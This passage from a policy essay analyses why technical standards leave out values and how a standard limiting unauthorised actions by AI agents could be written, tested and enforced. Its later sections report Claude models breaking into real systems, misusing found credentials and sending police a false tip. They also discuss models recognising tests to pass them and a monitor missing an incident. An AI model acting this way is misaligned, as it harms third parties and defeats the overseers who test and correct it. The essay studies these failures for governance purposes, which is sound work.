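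Companies do seem to resist limits on their own choices, but they often support limits that protect their property or help them sell.

### Arguments about mandate

Delegates at the ITU said that human rights assessments belonged to member states or other UN bodies. ISO accepted a similar condition before work began on ISO 26000, and it also bars its standards from telling users to obey the law. ISO (2019) explains that if only some standards told users to obey the law, readers might think there were two classes of standard. That reason is sensible, but the ban also stops a committee from taking a value from legislation by requiring compliance with it.

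The argument is strong when a body's constitution sets the boundary, as ICANN's bylaws do. The ITU seems to apply it more selectively, since its study groups already limit human exposure to electromagnetic fields.

The European committee is the best test of whether a mandate is enough to keep value commitments in a standard, because it had a mandate on fundamental rights and still let the provider decide what was acceptable. The IETF, by contrast, protected privacy by arguing that accommodating national wiretapping laws was not its job. So either side can argue from mandate, depending on who wants to change the existing text.

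### Whether anyone could check or define the limit

An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that a manager signed a risk assessment, but checking whether the system treats people fairly may take weeks and require access to data and knowledge of the particular use. Process requirements are therefore cheaper to certify, particularly when one standard covers banks, farms and steelworks. This helps explain why ISO 14001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are popular with certifiers, but not why committees leave out even limits that are easy to check, such as a cap on the gap in the hiring example. ISO 26000 doesn't fit this explanation well either, because its drafters could have written an auditable list of steps but ruled out certification altogether.

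Engineers give a better reason, which is that rights are too abstract to build, though some are much easier to turn into technical requirements than others. A programmer can't tell from "respect human dignity" what to change. But CADE's *Making technical standards work for humanity* (2025), a study of human rights in standards development, gives stronger privacy and better access for people with disabilities as examples of what a technical standard can influence. The designers of TLS 1.3 built some privacy protection into the protocol, and a programmer could delete a field for race from a database without a theory of equality.

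China's chatbot standard is the strongest evidence that vague values can be written into a standard. "Core socialist values" are at least as abstract as human rights, yet the drafters turned them into a list with pass marks, because one government had already decided what to forbid. When other standards leave values out, the reason is often that nobody has the authority to choose a definition.

### Taking the work elsewhere

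A committee may also weaken a rule because it expects the losing side to go to a rival body. *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights*, a submission from the American technology think tank ITIF, accuses China of this kind of forum shopping. In its account, China took New IP to the ITU, where governments decide, although the IETF already handled internet protocols. China couldn't get the Asian countries to present the plan jointly, so it had Malaysia take the lead. American and European governments then helped defeat the plan.

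The ITU has sometimes accepted work that the IETF would probably have resisted. In 2012 it approved a standard for deep packet inspection, in which network equipment reads the contents of traffic as well as its destination. ITIF objects that the standard includes an option for inspecting encrypted traffic and barely acknowledges the risk to privacy. But ITIF also says it is unclear who uses the standard, which matters because a new forum is of limited use if nobody adopts what it publishes.

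None of this shows that the threat of leaving causes committees to remove values. The IETF refused to design wiretaps even after considering that another body might do so, and ETSI's variant of TLS 1.3 didn't lead the IETF to change its text. The threat probably mattered most at ICANN, which can't ignore a rival as the IETF can, because its root zone is useful only as long as nearly everyone uses it.

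### Whether binding texts are thinner

The cases don't support a general rule that more binding texts contain less about outcomes, although the contrast between ISO 26000 and ISO/IEC 42001 suggests one.

| | Somebody can hold a company to the text | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| The text says something about outcomes | IEC 61508, TLS 1.3, ICANN's ban on fraud | ISO 26000, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* |
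| The text mainly describes steps | ISO 14001, ISO/IEC 42001, the European risk draft once cited | ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment |

Machine safety is the most important exception, but only a partial one, because IEC 61508 leaves the most contentious part, the choice of safety level, to others. TLS 1.3 is a clearer exception.

ISO/IEC 42005 is the opposite kind of exception to the rule, because it binds nobody and still sets no thresholds. Delegations also opposed the ITU checklist, even though it would not have bound any manufacturer. Whether a standard is binding seems to matter mainly when people already disagree about the value. If everyone agrees that a press shouldn't crush hands, enforcement gives them a reason to write the requirement more precisely.

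These cases aren't a random sample, so counting how many fall in each cell would prove nothing. But the exceptions show that a standard can be both firm and enforceable.

### Rivalry between states and the UN vote of November 2026

On 25 November 2026 the UN reported that the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, had approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the UN's count of 47 abstentions, while Russian outlets gave 42. Russia introduced the draft, and Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors.

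Russia's draft calls for respect, protection and promotion of human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, so Western states could not have objected that it left human rights out. An American-led resolution of March 2024 had used very similar language. The Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote, and more than 120 other states backed it, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024).

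The opponents in 2026 mostly talked about procedure:

- Ireland, for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks there.
- The United States said it favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.
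- The United Kingdom said the vote itself showed a lack of consensus.

Russia replied that the draft duplicated nothing. In *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, deputy UN ambassador Dmitry Chumakov said the text was free of politics and that Western states were using pretexts to delay decisions. Outsiders can't be sure which account of the delegations' motives is right, but on either one the dispute was about who sets the agenda and where, not about the sentence on human rights.

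This kind of agreement is easy to reach because the wording is general. Russia and China can endorse universal rights and still insist that each country's circumstances determine what the rights require. A standard that set a maximum gap in rejection rates would remove that freedom, so support for the UN wording is weak evidence that countries would support a numerical limit.

States can also change their positions on AI quickly, even when the text of a resolution changes little. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, when it warned of "a global governance regime". Yet in February 2026 the General Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN, with the United States and Paraguay against. Many states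 that opposed Russia's draft had no general objection to UN work on AI.

The November draft would have failed under ISO's rules. If all the countries had voted as P-members, only 58 per cent of the votes cast would have been in favour and 42 per cent against. But diplomats don't usually vote at ISO. Büthe and Mattli report in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) that states play little role in making ISO and IEC standards, and that influence depends on how well companies and other interested parties organise at home. Their survey covered ordinary industrial products in 2001 and 2002, well before governments treated AI as a strategic contest. State rivalry therefore explains events at the ITU and parts of ISO 26000 well, but explains ISO 14001 poorly. Whether it explains AI standards at ISO is an open question.

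### Is it a fault?

In *Engineering Rules* (2019), a history of standard-setting since 1880, JoAnne Yates and Craig Murphy make a historical case for keeping politics out of standards. After the Second World War, the founders of ISO worked to keep the Soviet Union in and to admit the defeated Axis countries, some of which joined before the UN admitted them. Yates told MIT Sloan that these engineers believed "standards should transcend politics". They probably could not have kept these members together if every standard had required agreement on rights.

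ITIF adds an argument about legitimacy. Governments express their values through laws, and people who want better protection should lobby legislators, who can be voted out. International standards are voluntary, so a democracy can ignore one it finds repugnant. Once a committee starts writing values into standards, authoritarian governments can press for theirs too. This last point is particularly strong for an organisation where every country has one vote.

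One of ITIF's own examples is a problem for its position. A Chinese proposal at the ITU would have required facial recognition systems to store features including race and skin colour. That standard would have contained values even if nobody had discussed them. ITIF answers that countries could refuse to use the standard, but this is harder for poorer countries that adopt ITU standards as policy.

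Laura DeNardis argued in *Protocol Politics* (2009) that designing internet protocols settles public policy questions, including privacy. Büthe and Mattli similarly describe the setting of product standards as a political process "conducted in technical language". Speakers at a July 2025 workshop also wanted people to stop treating standards as "apolitical technical artifacts", according to the Global Network Initiative's *OHCHR and GNI Workshop on Private Sector Leadership in Human Rights-Aligned Standard-Setting* (2025). Once people accept this, they can usefully ask which choices a committee makes and whether the people affected can find out in time.

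*Engineers as Visionaries?*, Büthe's review of Yates and Murphy's book, draws on conversations with engineers at a university in Munich. The engineers who valued standards worried that civil society was mostly absent from standard-setting, so the public could object only after the experts had misunderstood what it wanted. They also said that young engineers expect to look for the best technical solution and often leave in frustration when they meet commercial interests and coalition building. Büthe admits that this sample is small and informal, but it matches the pattern in the larger survey. Strauss, in *Engineering Rules, a Review*, finds that the book has some of the characteristics of hagiography and lacks attention to the other side.

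Unequal participation doesn't automatically justify putting more values into standards. If a closed committee of company experts is a bad place to decide how much privacy people should have, it remains one even when its members mean well. In *Engineer Rulers?*, the law professor Mendelson asks for transparency and a chance for everyone with a stake to take part before a private standard becomes a legal obligation. That would improve the decision whether or not the final standard set a limit.

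In defending neutrality, ITIF also assumes that legislators set the limits. But under the EU's AI Act, legislators left the acceptable level of risk to a standards committee, whose draft leaves it to companies. Anyone who followed ITIF's advice there would be lobbying a legislature that has already delegated that decision.

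## How AI safety and alignment requirements could be written and enforced

A standard for AI agents could set one modest requirement: "The system shall not act beyond what it was authorised to do." Rival governments could probably agree on this more easily than on a definition of fairness, and agents have already acted in ways that would violate it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies, though Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

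The committee could write this aim as a process requirement, a test method, a performance requirement or a prohibition. Before choosing, it would have to define "authorised", which is difficult.

### What "authorised" means

In one of these cases, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. The model submitted a false tip through a police page about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model therefore had permission under a rule that allows anything not forbidden, but not under a rule that allows only listed actions.

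The committee would also have to decide whose permission counts. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map. The person who set the task could not give permission to use somebody else's server. A workable definition therefore needs two parts:

- the action is on a written list of permissions that the deployer gives the system, and
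- the owner of any outside system that the action affects allows it.

A website owner's permission is often unclear, because few websites have rules for AI agents. The drafters might presume that an agent may read public pages but needs express permission to submit a form, change a record or use a credential.

A strict list also makes an agent less useful, since it has to stop and ask more often. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. Customers like persistence when an agent is trying to get around a software bug, so companies won't want to train it out completely.

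The list would also put a duty on people. Anthropic has examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and none specified which systems were in scope. Under this definition, whoever ran those exercises would have broken the standard before the models did anything.

### One aim, four clauses

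| Kind of clause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Process requirement | "The provider shall assess the risk of unauthorised actions, choose controls and record the remaining risk." |
| Test method | "Give the system tasks from the reference set, including some it cannot finish within its permissions. Compare its logged actions with the permission list and report the share of trials with an unauthorised action." |
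| Performance requirement | "The share of trials with an unauthorised action shall be below 1 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence." |
| Prohibition | "The provider shall not give the system tools, credentials or network access that its permission list does not cover." |

The process requirement adds little to ISO/IEC 42001. Nearly every national body could accept it, and any certifier could check it from the paperwork. A company could comply by recording that its agent sometimes submits forms without permission and having a manager accept the risk.

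The test method would also be fairly easy for governments to accept because it has no pass mark. Companies would argue about the reference tasks, since some would suit one company's product better than another's. Standards bodies already do this kind of work. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) mentions an IEEE project on measuring fairness and more than 15 ITU work items on assessing AI. An independent laboratory could repeat the test, but a company could train its model on the published tasks and raise its score without improving anything else. Keeping some tasks secret would help. But without a pass mark, a company could report an unauthorised action in every fifth trial and go on selling the agent.

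The performance requirement would divide the committee. Companies with well-behaved agents might welcome it, as makers of light curtains welcome safety integrity levels, but countries whose companies expected to fail could block it with just over a quarter of the votes. A tester would need access to the model and its logs. The easiest way to cheat is to write a very broad permission list, because an agent that may "use any website as needed" can hardly exceed its permissions. Requiring the owner's permission partly prevents this. An agent that refuses most tasks would also pass, so the standard would need a minimum for completed tasks, much as China's chatbot standard caps unnecessary refusals.

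The prohibition covers the tools and credentials a company gives its agent, which an inspector can check without predicting what the model will do. A flat rule that the agent "shall not act without authorisation" would put a company in violation after one mistake, and few companies could honestly promise to comply. Companies that sell narrow agents, such as one that only sorts invoices, could readily accept the narrower prohibition. It is much less effective for an agent that browses the web, because web access alone is enough to send a false tip to the police. A company could also comply fully and still sell an agent that picks up other people's credentials, such as the tokens that Mythos 5 found in the settings file and had not been given.

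### How many clean trials a limit needs

Testing can't show that an agent never fails. It can show that the failure rate is probably below some level. Let p be the chance of an unauthorised action in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

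(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials with no failures, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. To support the same claim, the tester needs about 4,750 trials if the plan allows one failure and about 6,300 if it allows two.

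This is a demanding test even for good products. An agent that fails once in 2,000 trials has half the failure rate the limit allows, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. An agent that fails once in 10,000 has a 74 per cent chance.

Companies would therefore want to retake a failed test, which creates another way to cheat. An agent with an average failure rate of 1 in 1,000 trials gets a clean record about 5 per cent of the time. If its maker runs the whole test 20 times and reports only the best result, it has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one clean record. The standard would have to require companies to register each attempt in advance and report all of them.

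Under a limit of 1 in 1,000, a service that carries out a million tasks a day could take up to 1,000 unauthorised actions daily and still comply. Showing that a system meets a limit of one in a million would take three million trials with no unauthorised actions. That may be practical for tasks that last a few seconds, but the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

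Other industries have much lower limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by trials alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Aircraft makers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts and their backups, which they can do because they know how the parts fail. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a large neural network.

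### When clean trials prove little

The 3/n rule works only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Results for Claude models show how much the choice of trials matters. Most of the results below come from Anthropic's own assessment of the break-ins. The 43 runs come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, as reported in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

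| Trials | Model | Runs with a break-in or other harmful or unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| About 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet | Several Claude models | 6, or 1 in 23,500 |
| 43 AISI cybersecurity tests with internet access switched on | Mythos 5 | 9, or about 1 in 5 |
| A simulated exercise with no solution within the permitted scope | Mythos 5 | About 8 in 10 |
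| The same exercise | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | About 3 in 10 |

The rows don't count exactly the same thing, and the models in the real incidents ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. But a company that could choose the trials in the top row would easily meet a limit of 1 in 1,000, while one that had to use the simulated exercise would fail almost at once. Anthropic had never run a test like that exercise before the incidents, and its pre-release checks gave no warning of such severe misbehaviour. Anthropic says that building tests that represent a system's real use is an open research problem.

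Trials can also be less independent than they look. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police the following year. The tests put it in extreme situations, including one in which it could frame someone for financial crimes. According to the system card, which Willison quotes, the tests were many similar variants of three scenarios. If a model reacts to every variant of a scenario in the same way, a thousand variants give little more evidence than three trials, and three clean trials put the upper bound on the failure rate at 63 per cent. Anthropic withheld the full results because Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was in a test, and Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour to be representative.

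Researchers agree more about whether models can recognise tests than about how this affects the models' behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the evidence. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that frontier models could tell records of tests from records of real use well above chance. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that raising or lowering a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) added and removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models, and found at most small effects on the models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments with 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which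 kind of awareness they measured.

An agent that usually recognises tests can pass a failure-rate threshold that it exceeds in real use. Suppose an agent acts without authorisation in 1 of every 100 real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99 of every 100 tests. In 3,000 trials, the tester should expect 0.3 failures. The agent therefore has a 74 per cent chance of passing with no failures, although its real failure rate is ten times the limit of 1 in 1,000.

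Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark whose authors include UK government researchers, points out that a model may behave badly because it recognises that nothing in a simulation has consequences. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in Anthropic's exercise only after correctly stating that it was a simulation, so the figure of 3 in 10 may overstate what they would do in real life. But Mythos 5 had also said it was in a simulation while it uploaded malicious software to a real public repository. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, accepted the claim and missed the incident. When Anthropic replayed the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model generally carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Testers therefore can't safely excuse an action on the grounds that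 the model said it was only a test.

Real use would be a better source of trials. An auditor could draw 3,000 tasks at random from an agent's logs each month and look for unauthorised actions. The sample would resemble real use, and the model would have no test to recognise. But this method finds harm only afterwards, exposes customers' data to the auditor, and depends on somebody noticing the violation. Anthropic took from 18 July to 28 September to discover the false tip.

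A sample of this size cannot protect against an action that happens once in a million tasks and kills thousands of people. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note that there are no relevant historical data on loss of control. Developers therefore mostly set thresholds for a model's capabilities and use them as a proxy for risk. They then don't have to predict how often a model will do something dangerous, but they again face the problem that a model may recognise the test and hide its abilities. The score also doesn't directly measure the harm that the threshold is supposed to prevent.

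### Which aims rival states share

The EU's code, California's SB 53 and China's safety framework all address AI assistance with mass-casualty weapons and loss of control over AI. These shared concerns are a better basis for an international standard than anything the three have in common on speech or discrimination. A rule about authorisation suits these concerns because countries can accept it without agreeing on what to authorise.

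An agent can stay within its authorisation and still do terrible things. A government could authorise an agent to find and delete every post that criticises the president, and an agent that deleted exactly those posts would pass all four clauses. The standard would give the deployer control over the agent without making the agent's aims match what the public wants, which is also part of what many people mean by alignment.

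Agreement on that broader kind of alignment is much less likely. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues describe a dispute over whose values an AI system should follow, because its developers are a small, unrepresentative group with a profit motive. Some researchers have designed methods for balancing competing views inside a model, but others call this "pluralism washing" because it leaves the developers' power untouched. An international committee could still agree on how to measure unequal treatment, for example, and leave national laws to set how much is allowed.

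Standards can also be difficult to write when governments share an aim. Governments want to stop terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon, but they may not want the same rules to apply to their own armed forces. A committee also can't publish a good test of whether a model helps with such a weapon, because an attacker could learn from the questions which steps matter most. ISO's public enquiries are far better suited to defining authorised action than to developing that test, which a few government laboratories would have to keep secret.

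### Who could enforce a limit

Standards bodies can't fine anyone, so a limit needs an enforcer from outside.

| Route | Precedent | Enforcer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards supply definitions and tests, and law sets the limit | Aviation safety | A national regulator | Legislators may leave out the number |
| Regional harmonised standards | EU product safety law | Public authorities in each member state | The committee may leave the number to companies |
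| A treaty or club of states | The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Member states, through trade restrictions | Violations are hard to detect, and a major power may stay out |
| Procurement, insurance and liability | Insurers' inspections of steam boilers | Buyers, insurers and courts | Nobody can price an unprecedented disaster |
| Outside evaluators with access | Oversight of company auditors in the United States | A body that supervises the evaluators | The developer controls the access |

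Law has the best record of setting limits. In American aviation, the regulator, not the manufacturer, decides how often catastrophic failures may happen. The British nuclear regulator uses two figures, which Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues also cite. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A similar pair of figures for unauthorised actions by AI agents would let a regulator ban the worst agents without knowing the exact point at which an agent becomes safe.

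A regulator can also require a company to argue that its system is safe. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an installation is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites the resulting 1992 regulations, along with the car industry's ISO 26262, as the kind of support that frontier AI lacks. Safety cases work best for mature technology, though, and a persuasive document about a poorly understood model could give the regulator false confidence.

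Splitting the work lets countries with different limits share one standard. But someone in each country still has to choose the numerical limit, and the EU's "acceptable" risk and California's abandoned ban on dangerous releases show how easily legislators avoid choosing one.

Regional standards can reach many countries at once, and a bloc can agree on things the whole world can't. The EU could ask its standards bodies for an explicit limit on unauthorised actions, and foreign companies would have to take it seriously if they wanted to sell there. So far, the European committee has missed its deadlines and left providers to decide what level of risk is acceptable. A precise request would take that decision away from providers but might cause further delays.

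A treaty could set limits for more countries. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set schedules for cutting named chemicals and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed outside, which gave those countries a reason to join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends a conditional safety treaty, also covers proposals for the international standards on terminology, evaluations and risk management that such a treaty would need. Violations would be harder to detect than with chemicals, which are made in factories and shipped across borders, because a company can run a dangerous model on its own servers without anyone outside noticing.

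For now, the closest thing to a club is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members, including the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The network shares good practice in testing and could supply methods to standards bodies. It has no power over companies, and a limit its members agreed on would not bind Chinese developers in China.

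Buyers could act before ISO or a legislature does. A ministry, for example, could put the limit of 1 in 1,000 into its next tender. Insurers have also enforced safety rules before. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured and could refuse to cover dangerous ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers could help write credible AI standards, because they lose money if a standard doesn't reduce harm and lose clients if it is too burdensome. Most of those clients would be companies that build on or use AI models, so the pressure on frontier developers would be indirect. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to estimate the odds, but insurers can't do the same for loss of control of an AI, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt them.

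Liability has a similar gap, because the owner of a hacked server can sue the developer only after finding out whose agent hacked it. The Philadelphia police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them.

All these enforcers need trustworthy test results, so outside evaluators matter. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), frontier companies largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public learns. Anthropic's agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is relatively generous. METR can see records from beyond the period of the break-ins and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. But the agreement lasts eight weeks, and METR needs Anthropic's consent to extend it. Anthropic says it will give METR as much time as it needs, but METR could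 not enforce this.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a body to supervise the evaluators, with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as its main precedent. Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. An AI version would set minimum standards for evaluators, accredit them, and fine them or withdraw their credentials for serious violations. The job looks manageable because, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes, only a few companies build frontier models. But the body can't help much if developers may refuse evaluators access, so the law would also have to guarantee that access.

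### Whether it is too early

In 2019, before today's agents existed, Peter Cihon of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued in *Standards for AI Governance* that international standards could spread safe practices and build trust among states and laboratories. He urged AI developers and researchers to help write them.

Researchers writing more recently are less sure that standards bodies can keep up. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared five companies' safety frameworks with the main international standards on risk management. The companies' frameworks address specific dangers of frontier AI but often don't explain why a threshold is set where it is. The standards are more systematic, but they are abstract and were not written with frontier AI in mind. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and IEC every three to twelve. According to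 *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, drafters must therefore either revise specific requirements as fast as the technology changes or rely on phrases such as "state of the art", which give an auditor little to check against.

An early standard could also do harm. If a committee had set the tests for unauthorised actions in 2025, it would probably have left out exercises that can't be solved by permitted means, since Anthropic itself hadn't thought of them. Mythos 5 might then have earned a certificate. Under a European-style presumption of conformity, a regulator would have had to rebut the presumption that the model complied before acting on the incidents.

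Waiting also carries risks. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) warns that if the formal bodies are too slow, the practices of dominant companies will become standards by default, and nobody will be able to fit a coherent system around them later. It cites the early internet, when TCP/IP, which was developed quickly and openly, outpaced the more rigid OSI project. OSI was a project of ISO, itself a formal standards body, so the example is not entirely encouraging for such bodies.

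AI companies' own frameworks are already being used in place of safety standards. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores twelve developers against 65 criteria, notes that legislation increasingly uses these frameworks as a point of reference. So if standards bodies wait for better science, the companies' thresholds will stay in use.

Standards bodies should start with the requirements that will go out of date slowly. These include the definition of an authorised action, the format of logs, the duty to report every test attempt and the terms on which evaluators get access. They also include reports of serious incidents, which Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues found that the general risk management standards do not explicitly require. The reference tasks and the limit could go into a separate document that a regulator or a government laboratory can replace within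 months.

A committee might publish the easier half of a standard and never set the limit. One safeguard would be to make certificates expire after, say, two years unless a regulator has set one. Companies that wanted to keep their certificates would then have a reason to want a limit too.
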